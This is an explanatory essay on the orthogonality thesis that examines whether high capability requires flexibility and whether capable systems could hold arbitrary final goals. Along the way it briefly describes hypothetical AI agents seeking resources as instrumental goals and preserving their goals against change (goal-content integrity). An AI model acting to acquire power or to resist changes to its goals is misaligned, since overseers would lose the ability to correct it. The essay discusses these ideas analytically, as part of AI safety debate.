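# Does high capability require flexible behaviour, and can a capable system still have any goal?

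## What do capability, flexibility and independent goals mean here?

The orthogonality thesis, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals. It matters most to the debate over whether very capable AI systems would be safe. If it is true, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that the machine will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. Some critics argue that a very capable agent must cope with circumstances its makers never foresaw, and that an agent this flexible might not keep its original goal. Others conclude from the same flexibility that goals and ability are separate. Much of the disagreement comes from words with several meanings, chiefly "flexibility", "goal" and "orthogonality".

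"Capability" is how well a system achieves results over a range of tasks and environments. The range has to be specified, because a chess program can be extremely capable at chess and incapable of everything else.

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If each point on a graph of intelligence against final goals stands for a possible agent, the thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

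Bostrom deliberately defines "intelligence" narrowly, as something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and so highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, an agent might plan brilliantly and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. His thesis therefore doesn't apply to "intelligence" defined to include good judgement about ends.

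The thin definition assumes that an agent's knowledge and reasoning can be separate from the standards by which it ranks outcomes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this. It argues that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence already includes values.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis with "more or less" and gives examples of possible exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A set of motivations may also have to connect properly with an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's own, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

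Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, written at the same Oxford institute, but says more bluntly that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, for example, would achieve little. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. His exceptions depend on how complex a goal is or whether it refers to the agent's own mind, so they don't exclude a goal for being cruel or pointless.

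### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps with a final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such an AI would not value steel, money, electricity or a knowledge of physics for their own sake, but it would pursue all of them because each leads to more paperclips. It would drop any of them as soon as it found a better way to get paperclips.

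The orthogonality thesis is about final goals only. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that agents with different final goals will often share instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. A paperclip maximiser and a machine devoted to computing the digits of pi might both spend years acquiring energy and computers, and an observer who saw only those years could not easily tell them apart.

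Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) asks what separates goals from states such as reflexes and habits. It suggests that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with new knowledge about the world to guide action flexibly. On either account, having a goal already requires some flexibility. Flexibility as such can therefore hardly threaten the independence of goals, so it matters which kind is at issue.

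### Three claims under one name

The weakest version of the thesis, the possibility claim, is that highly intelligent agents with arbitrary final goals can exist. Bostrom's wording commits him only to this, and he adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Armstrong likewise distinguishes agents that can exist in theory from agents that people could build. The possibility claim requires only one suitable design among all the possible ones, so it can be true even if some designs cannot easily be given certain goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of such a design in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend). AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and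 it would not be easy to rework it to care about creating diamonds in the outside world.

Yudkowsky also states a stronger version, the no-extra-difficulty claim, on which an arbitrary goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. In his thought experiment, aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble with the job. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and then look for one that would produce many. An agent that desires paperclips for their own sake faces the same two questions. On the stronger version, it can be at least as good at answering them as the people the aliens hired, and it needs no blind spot or quirk of design to keep pursuing paperclips.

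The no-extra-difficulty claim allows for goals that are hard in themselves. No payment would enable anyone to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at once, and an agent with that final goal would fail too. The claim would be false if an agent that valued a goal for its own sake had to be less capable than one paid to pursue it. In Yudkowsky's example of how this might happen, an agent that truly valued paperclips would have to be a little dim, so as not to notice that its project was pointless, while a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay could be as clever as it liked. That would refute the no-extra-difficulty claim, but the possibility claim could still be true if a somewhat dim agent were still very intelligent.

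The prediction claim is that the capable systems people actually build may well end up with arbitrary goals. It does not follow from either of the other claims. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) illustrates this with evolution. A species that strives for its own extinction is possible, but we should not expect natural selection to produce one. Similarly, the targets and training methods that AI developers choose favour some goals over others.

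A premise about how people make such systems can help move from the possibility claim towards a prediction. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a forum post by Richard Ngo, proposes one called the "process orthogonality thesis". It divides the making of an intelligent, goal-directed system into a process that builds in the intelligence and a process that builds in the goals, and holds that either could vary greatly without much effect on how well the other works. This thesis could easily be false even if the possibility claim is true. If the training that makes a system intelligent also shapes its goals, the two processes are not separate in practice.

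People do confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises advocates for moving from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely, and sometimes to the much stronger claim that intelligence tells us nothing about motivation. The word "orthogonal" encourages this, since many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a poll that the essay reports, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 took it to be a claim about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the essay acknowledges that ambiguous wording may have affected the first result and a reader's early comment the second, but the near-opposite majorities still suggest that the name confuses people.

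The labels "strong" and "weak" also vary in meaning. Yudkowsky's strong thesis is that combining high intelligence with any given goal adds no extra difficulty, and his weak thesis is only that the combination is possible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the strong thesis as the claim that nearly any intelligence level and final goal are compatible in any given environment. Its weak thesis is that for nearly any such pair there are some environments in which they are compatible. The paper offers counterexamples only to its own strong thesis, so a reader who assumed Yudkowsky's definitions would misjudge what they refute.

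### Four things called flexibility

A thermostat responds differently to different inputs. When the room is too cold it switches the heating on, and when the room is warm enough it switches the heating off. This is the bare minimum of behavioural flexibility, which in its full sense means acting differently, and suitably, as the situation changes, including in situations the system has not met before. A thermostat has nothing of the fuller kind. If the boiler breaks down it goes on sending the same signal. It is a rigid system, one whose responses do not adapt outside the situations for which someone built or trained it. (It does bring very different rooms to the same temperature, so by Armstrong's test it might even have a goal, which shows how informal the test is.)

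A chess program is flexible about means because it finds new ways to reach the same goal, which is to win. It may sacrifice its queen in one game and protect a pawn in the next, and it can find good moves in positions that no one has ever played. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use chess computers to illustrate Bostrom's graph, since these machines share one goal but differ in strength. They also observe that the program has no knowledge of anything beyond its board of 64 squares. Its range is therefore tiny, even though it is very flexible about means.

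Like the chess program, a self-driving car has a goal that its designers fixed, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Engineers call the car autonomous, but as the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig notes in *Fully autonomous AI*, they mean only that it chooses suitable actions by itself in the many situations it meets.

Flexibility about tasks is the ability to pursue many different goals when someone assigns them. A route planner that accepts any address has this flexibility, because it uses the same map and search procedure whether the user enters a hospital or a beach. The user always chooses the destination, but it is not obvious how to describe the planner's goal. One could say that it takes on a new goal with each address, that it has always had the single goal of finding a good route to whatever address the user enters, or that it has no goal of its own.

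Changing vocation may be an example of goal revision, which is changing one's own final goals, depending on what the person valued. Suppose a lawyer retrains as a nurse. If she wanted above all to help people and decided that nursing would do more good, she has changed only an instrumental goal and shown flexibility about means. She has revised a final goal if she valued practising law for its own sake and now values caring for the sick instead. Her outward behaviour could be the same in both cases. Bostrom gives a similar case in which someone decides to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they do not particularly do so yet. He does not count even this as a clear-cut change at the deepest level, since the person may already have had a final value that the new attachment fulfils.

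Totschnig uses "full autonomy" only for agents that choose their own goal, which is closer to what Kant meant by autonomy. Müller and Cannon's main distinction is similar. Instrumental intelligence finds ways to reach a given goal, while general intelligence, with humans as the model, can also reflect on the goal.

### Independence is not preservation

The independence of goals concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible. Goal preservation is an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, roughly because its future self is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, discusses it separately from the orthogonality thesis, and allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it in a bargain.

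The claim that highly intelligent minds can have all sorts of final goals and the claim that they keep those goals could each be true without the other. Armstrong argues only that agents with the various combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, and says explicitly that he is not trying to show that the two vary freely over time. Even if every intelligent mind drifted from one final goal to another, there could be highly intelligent minds with all sorts of goals at any moment. It could also be that every mind keeps its final goal, but only a handful of goals are compatible with high intelligence.

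*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent's successive final goals as a path through the space of possible goals, and examines which points can be endpoints, where the goals stop changing. If there is only one possible endpoint, say an objectively true morality, designers have no lasting choice about the goals of a superintelligent AI. The paper associates the orthogonality thesis with the opposite extreme, in which most points are possible endpoints. This is a stronger claim than the one Armstrong defends, because it requires goals that last.

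The no-extra-difficulty claim also partly concerns whether an agent can preserve its goal. Yudkowsky grants that it would count against orthogonality if an agent had special trouble making sure it kept pursuing its goal whenever that goal was something other than kindness to all sapient life. Evidence that intelligent agents revise their final goals could therefore count against the no-extra-difficulty claim without refuting the possibility claim.

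Both sides of the dispute can appeal to flexibility. Defenders of independence can argue that a mind able to pursue any goal would apply the same knowledge and planning to each, so its ability is separable from its goals and almost any goal could be its final one. Critics can reply that a mind flexible enough to be generally intelligent could examine its own goals as readily as anything else. It would then revise those goals, and might not keep an arbitrary final goal.

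## Is flexibility part of what intelligence means?

Critics who expect a very intelligent agent to revise its goals must link intelligence to flexibility. The quickest way is to define intelligence as flexibility, so that nothing rigid counts as intelligent. Most definitions of intelligence mention flexibility or something close to it, but they differ over which kind. A definition can require an agent to find new ways to reach its goals, or to take on new tasks, without requiring it to reconsider its final goals.

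### Descartes's universal instrument

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a human being from a machine built to look like one. The first is conversation. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it, but he thought it could never reply sensibly to whatever people said, as even the dullest humans can.

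Descartes's second test is breadth of action. A machine might do many things as well as any human, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted only from the arrangement of its parts. *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reprints an English version that calls reason "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. Descartes concluded that no machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables people to.

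This argument depends on the long-held assumption that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, tells the story of the Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in Vienna in 1770. The engineer Robert Willis argued in 1821 that no mere mechanism could vary its operations to suit the changing circumstances of a game, so a human mind must be behind it. There was indeed a person hidden in the cabinet, but Willis was wrong about what a mechanism can do. A modern chess program applies one search procedure to every position, so a single arrangement of parts produces a wide variety of suitable moves.

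The tests themselves can outlive that assumption. Descartes's idea was that excellence at a few things is poor evidence of intelligence, and that the way to find out more is to change the situation. This requires behavioural flexibility over the whole of life, and flexibility about tasks too, since life sets people many different ones. Neither test requires the machine to reconsider what it is trying to achieve. (Descartes did not think reason was indifferent to ends. Elsewhere in the *Discourse* he says that the will pursues only what the understanding presents to it as good. But a machine could pass both tests whether or not that was true of it.)

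### The digger wasp

The best-known story about rigid behaviour in animals also depends on changing the situation. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. The story goes that this once happened forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp as an example for about thirty years.

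Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the experiment on a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. This wasp abandoned the inspection after four removals on one day, four on the next, and seven on the last. A popular science book of 1931 gave Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph. An engineer's 1963 retelling, which Dennett and Hofstadter quoted, kept the forty repetitions but left out the Peckhams' result.

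The most systematic data that Keijzer found come from Jane Brockmann, who in 1985 reported tests on 31 wasps whose prey was moved up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The popular story therefore describes a large minority of these wasps fairly well, but not the species as a whole. Brockmann also thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck in the nest. Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so they would have to learn a new manoeuvre to skip the visit.

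The same animal can also be rigid in one routine and flexible in another. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends studied a digger wasp that looks after several nests at once. She checks the larva and its remaining caterpillars in each nest and adjusts how much food she brings, sometimes a day later. Yet when Baerends kept moving her caterpillar, she would repeat the routine for drawing it into the nest up to twenty times, and someone who had seen only that experiment would have badly underestimated her flexibility.

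### What psychologists count as flexibility

Halina uses the wasp to argue against what she calls the Standard View of intelligence. On this view, organisms are intelligent if they adapt to new situations by imagining, planning and reasoning about causes, but not if they rely on innate programs and associative learning, which links stimuli, actions and outcomes through experience. Halina objects that these supposedly simple mechanisms also produce flexible behaviour. In one experiment on imprinting, a textbook case of instinct, researchers showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of objects that were either alike or different. The ducklings later preferred pairs of unfamiliar objects that stood in the same abstract relation.

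She does accept a broad account of intelligent behaviour as flexibly achieving one's goals in a wide range of situations. Her two conditions for it come from the philosopher Ellen Fridland, and both take the goal as given. The agent must reach its goal, and it must do so by changing its behaviour or thinking as circumstances require. An animal that varied its behaviour at random would fail the first condition.

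More flexibility is not always better. Halina cites research by Alison Gopnik and colleagues in which children were more willing than adults to adopt an unfamiliar hypothesis that fitted the evidence. This helps children with problems that have unusual solutions, but exploring so freely also makes mistakes more likely. Because the right amount of flexibility depends on an organism's circumstances, Halina doubts that one scale of intelligence could fit every species. Halina treats "intelligence" as an umbrella term that points researchers towards a class of phenomena.

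Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, define flexibility more narrowly, as behaviour whose governing rules can change with experience throughout the animal's life. A male fruit fly starts a rigid courtship sequence when he detects the pheromones of a receptive female. An animal with six such routines is more versatile than one with two, but that doesn't make it flexible. The definition deliberately leaves out the mechanism, since a simple one might produce the same behaviour as a sophisticated one. Chimpanzees, for example, predict one another's actions very well. Some researchers conclude that they understand what other chimpanzees believe and want, while others think they respond only to outward cues.

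In such cases, Mikhalevich and colleagues look for further evidence in an animal's brain and way of life. Gates Cambridge's *Towards a smarter definition of intelligence* (2017) illustrates this with two molluscs. The octopus hunts moving, scattered prey and has excellent memory and a brain region devoted to learning and memory. The nautilus scavenges whatever crosses its path, has poor long-term memory and lacks that region. Flexible behaviour is stronger evidence of complex cognition when the animal also lives in an unpredictable environment and has suitable brain tissue.

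It's also unclear whether flexibility is a single trait. Logan (2016), in *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, tested great-tailed grackles on two tasks, one based on Aesop's fable of the crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water, and the other on learning which colour goes with food. The birds were flexible in both, but a bird's flexibility in one task did not correlate with its flexibility in the other, and the faster learners were not the most flexible. Only a handful of birds took part, so the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. The link between flexibility and problem solving is also unsettled. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures* cites earlier grackle research in which flexibility did affect how well birds found new ways into a puzzle box.

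In *How far will a behaviourally flexible invasive bird go to innovate?* (2016), Logan gave grackles problems that required new behaviour. None used a stick to reach food, even after watching a person do it, and none pulled up a vertical string unprompted. Yet the birds could, in her words, "change their preferences when a task changes", as long as they could do so using behaviours they already had.

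The word "preferences" could mislead someone interested in final goals. A grackle that has learned to look for food in one colour of container, and then switches to another colour when the food moves, has changed its preference about where to look, but it wants food throughout. This is flexibility about means. So are most of the cases that comparative psychologists study, since their experiments usually rely on a hungry animal's interest in food.

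### Flexible in the service of a goal

Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues that intelligent behaviour must be both purposive and flexible. Someone who presses a light switch to light the room may be acting intelligently, but someone who leans on it by accident is not. Pouring from a bottle into a glass is flexible because a competent pourer adjusts to how much liquid is in each. Zipoli Caiani adds that we can compare the intelligence of two behaviours only if they share a goal, as when we judge one ancient technique for making stone flakes cleverer than another. If one toolmaker stopped caring about flakes halfway through, we could no longer make that comparison, and his change of goal would not show that he was more or less intelligent.

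Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, gives a fuller account. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. By general he means suitable in a variety of circumstances. Flexible behaviour changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain, and adaptive behaviour changes suitably in the light of past experience. He offers this as a working characterisation that people can apply to animals and machines alike, and not as a strict definition, so he is content with vague boundaries and exceptions. (One famous objection concerns an imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible input. He sets it aside as too contrived to matter.)

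Coelho Mollo's account excludes systems that perform well at only one kind of task. He describes the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as rational within their games but not intelligent. This is reasonable given what he means by "intelligent", but the label doesn't change what the systems can do, and AlphaGo still outplays people at Go.

When he surveys existing definitions, he describes goal-directedness as "forming and pursuing goals appropriate to the circumstances". Forming goals need not mean revising final ones, since most of the goals that people form in response to circumstances are instrumental, like deciding to catch an earlier train. His own account refers instead to behaviour that is appropriate in light of goals the system "plausibly possesses". That wording requires only flexibility about means and enough breadth to cope with a variety of circumstances.

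The boldest claim comes from research on human intelligence, where Birney and Beckmann (2022) argue in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* that intelligence is, at its core, how well a person adapts as the demands of a task or an environment change. They object that conventional tests don't measure this, because the tests rank people by their scores on fixed problems, and a ranking need not reveal what happens within any one person. They recommend tasks that change as the person works on them. The examiner still sets these tasks and decides what counts as doing well.

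### A sum over environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter produced the best-known mathematical definition. In words, as Halina quotes them, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they make this exact. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

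- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule by which it chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
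- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its results.

If there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

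| Agent | Reward at weight 1/2 | Reward at weight 1/4 | Reward at weight 1/8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Better generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Weaker generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The better generalist outscores the specialist, but the weaker one scores lower, even though the specialist is useless in two of the three environments. With these weights, a generalist must score a little over 0.57 in every environment to beat the specialist. Breadth therefore helps an agent's score, but an agent can make up for a lack of breadth by excelling in the environment with the most weight.

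The full measure includes infinitely many environments, and the agent is not told which one it is in. One environment might reward pressing the left button, and another, equally simple, might reward pressing the right. An agent that always presses left does perfectly in the first and gets nothing in the second. An agent that tries both buttons and sticks with the one that is rewarded does nearly perfectly in both. A high score therefore normally requires flexibility about tasks and about the means used within each one.

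Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this justification. Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite total, but it's much less clear why the weights should depend on simplicity. The measure is also difficult to use in practice because it is only "asymptotically computable", as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A calculation can approach the true value, but we can never be sure that it has reached it.

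The choice of reference machine raises a worse problem. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a description depends on the language. By a standard theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. But that number can be large, and even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the three-environment example, if the first environment needs 3 bits on a different machine and the third needs only 1, the weights become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The specialist's score then falls to 0.125, while the weaker generalist still gets 0.4375.

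In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which its score comes as close as you like to the highest score possible on that machine. Suppose the machine's shortest program generates an environment that rewards the agent for following the chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. If every other environment needs a very long program, this one accounts for almost all of the score. So if the chosen policy is to always press left, an agent that does this scores close to the maximum.

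So the formula requires flexibility only if the reference machine doesn't happen to favour some rigid policy. Most people would reasonably reject the machine I have just described as contrived, but there is no agreed mathematical criterion for separating contrived machines from natural ones. Whoever chooses the machine has to supply the judgement that intelligence should be flexible.

### Learning new skills efficiently

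François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system's skill may come from intelligence, but developers can also produce it by building in knowledge or giving the system huge amounts of practice. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

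Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, but one needs twenty games of practice and the other needs twenty million. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, their scores would differ only because of the rewards they lost while learning. Chollet would consider the first program far more intelligent because it gained the same skill from far less experience. His formula roughly divides the difficulty of the generalisation by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, then averages over tasks.

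Chollet also wants the tasks to be new to the developers, not only to the system. A developer who foresees a situation can build in a response to it, and then some of the flexibility the system shows is the developer's. Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI, to test for the kind of learning he has in mind.

Chollet's definition requires a strong kind of flexibility about tasks, the ability to become good at tasks nobody prepared the system for. This resembles the requirement of Mikhalevich and colleagues that experience should be able to change the rules of behaviour. The definition also separates intelligence from capability, since a chess engine that never learns anything new can be superhuman at chess and have next to no intelligence by this standard. But each task in Chollet's scheme has a scoring rule that the system does not choose, so a system can learn quickly how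 to do well at a task without considering whether it is worth doing.

### From flexible intelligence to changing goals

One could argue from these definitions that a highly capable agent is liable to change its final goals. The premises would be that a highly capable agent is intelligent, that intelligence requires flexibility, and that a flexible agent can change its final goals as readily as anything else. The first premise is false on some definitions, as the chess engine shows. The third assumes a kind of flexibility that none of the accounts above requires.

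Legg and Hutter's measure illustrates the gap because its rewards come from the environment. Imagine an agent that cares nothing for reward and whose only final goal is to grow tomatoes. In an environment that rewards sorting coins, it will score badly, however good it is at gardening. It could score well with its final goal unchanged if it sorted coins because it expected the reward to help it grow tomatoes later. It could also score well if it stopped caring about tomatoes and came to value coin-sorting for its own sake. The formula counts the reward in each case but has no term for the agent's own goal or for any change in it.

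Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is consistent with a goal that never changes. They derived their measure from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the actions with the greatest expected reward. On a given reference machine, no agent scores higher than AIXI. It will sort coins or grow tomatoes depending on which is rewarded, so it is as flexible about tasks as the measure can require. Yet it maximises reward from its first action to its last, and nothing it learns can change that. No real computer could run AIXI, so the example provides little evidence about the machines people build.

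A critic could reply that AIXI takes on a new goal in every environment, and so constantly revises its goals. This is the same ambiguity as in the route planner example. If we describe AIXI as adopting a goal whenever the rewards change, then it adopts whatever goal the environment sets and never weighs one against another, which is very different from thinking about its final goal and judging it inadequate.

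The critic might do better to argue from how minds work instead of from definitions, and claim that whatever enables an agent to learn its way around any new environment would also lead it to question its own goals. This may be true, but a definition of "intelligence" cannot establish it. That would take evidence about how such agents reason and learn, or an argument about what any such agent must be like.

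Müller and Cannon define general intelligence to include reflection on goals, so by their definition an agent that can't reflect on its goals isn't generally intelligent. But defining intelligence this way doesn't make capable systems reflect on their goals. Engineers might still build a system that plans, invents and persuades better than any human and never reconsiders its final goal. Its effects on the world would be the same whether or not we called it intelligent.

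A definition can fix which systems a claim covers and reveal when an argument changes the meaning of "flexible" halfway through. It can also do harm if it includes too much. Mikhalevich and colleagues warn that if researchers define flexible behaviour as the product of complex thought, they can no longer use it as evidence of complex thought. The same problem arises if someone defines intelligence to include revising odd final goals. If a very clever system kept such a goal for years, they would stop calling it intelligent, and no observation could count against the view that intelligence leads to better goals.

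## Can a rigid system be highly capable?

A system that never adapts might still get excellent results, whether or not we call it intelligent. In principle, there is no limit to how capable a rigid system can be if someone has prepared a good response to every situation it will meet. Nobody can prepare for everything, so in practice its capability depends on how varied its surroundings are.

### A machine that looks up its replies

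In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation without thinking. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

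Block starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the selected strings. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

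This machine has a sensible reply to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are playing each other, and his excellent results are no evidence that he is clever.

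If engineers build general ways of learning and solving problems into a machine, however, Block says that the intelligence it displays is its own. He also argues that the lookup method extends beyond conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, and there are only finitely many such series of a given length. In principle, programmers could therefore list a suitable action for each series and give a robot every behavioural capacity that a person has.

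In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the argument. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that its linguistic behaviour reveals this, not the process inside it. The dispute matters a good deal for the word "intelligence" but much less for capability, which is about results. In an hour of typed conversation, Block's machine would give answers as good as the best its programmers could think of, so a rigid system can be highly capable in principle.

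Nobody could build the full list, though. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 50,000 different tokens, the number of possible 100-token strings, each about 75 English words long, is 50,000^100, or about 10^470. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole string, the full list would need about 10^390 universes.

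Most of those strings are gibberish, and Block's list leaves out any in which the machine's replies make no sense. He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree in which the programmers store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. But the interrogator can type gibberish too, and the programmers must store replies to that as well. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible inputs. Even with only ten plausible choices for each of those 50 tokens, there are 10^50, about the number of atoms in the Earth. Such an exchange would take only a few minutes, and an hour's conversation could run to thousands of tokens.

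So Descartes was right that no machine could contain a separate arrangement for everything people might say to it. A real machine that converses on any subject has to work out most of its replies, using a method that takes up far less space than a list of them would.

### A fixed mechanism can produce varied behaviour

The mechanism of Block's machine never changes. It searches the same list in the same way before every reply, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Yet its behaviour varies with every input, and within a conversation it can seem to learn. If the interrogator says her name is Anna and twenty minutes later asks the machine what her name is, it prints "Anna", because it looks up the whole conversation so far and the programmers kept only strings in which the answer is right. If she had said her name was Maria, the machine would have been searching a different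 part of the list.

A music box, by contrast, has a fixed mechanism and also plays the same tune every time. Most computing is more like Block's machine, in which the mechanism is fixed but the behaviour varies. A processor's circuits stay the same whether it is running a chess program or a payroll. A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them, and developers normally freeze them before people use the network. A chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, but its tenth reply depends on everything that came before it.

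We therefore can't infer that a system is rigid from the fact that its mechanism is fixed. Rigidity shows up outside the situations for which someone built or trained the system. Block's machine meets no such situation for an hour. A minute later it has no entry for whatever the interrogator types next, and it can't reply at all. An observer who left after fifty minutes would have seen nothing but suitable responses to an unpredictable partner. (By Chollet's definition of intelligence, the credit for those responses would go to the programmers.)

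### How much variety a system needs

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a system needs to keep its results steady. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes this result, the law of requisite variety, as "a very simple theorem of information theory".

Suppose a dial like a clock face has a single hand, which ought to point to twelve. Every morning the hand is at one of the twelve hours, and nobody can predict which. A machine can leave the hand alone, turn it forward four hours, or turn it forward eight. For example, it can bring the hand to one by turning it eight hours from five or four hours from nine. By choosing well every morning, the machine can always bring the hand to twelve, one, two or three.

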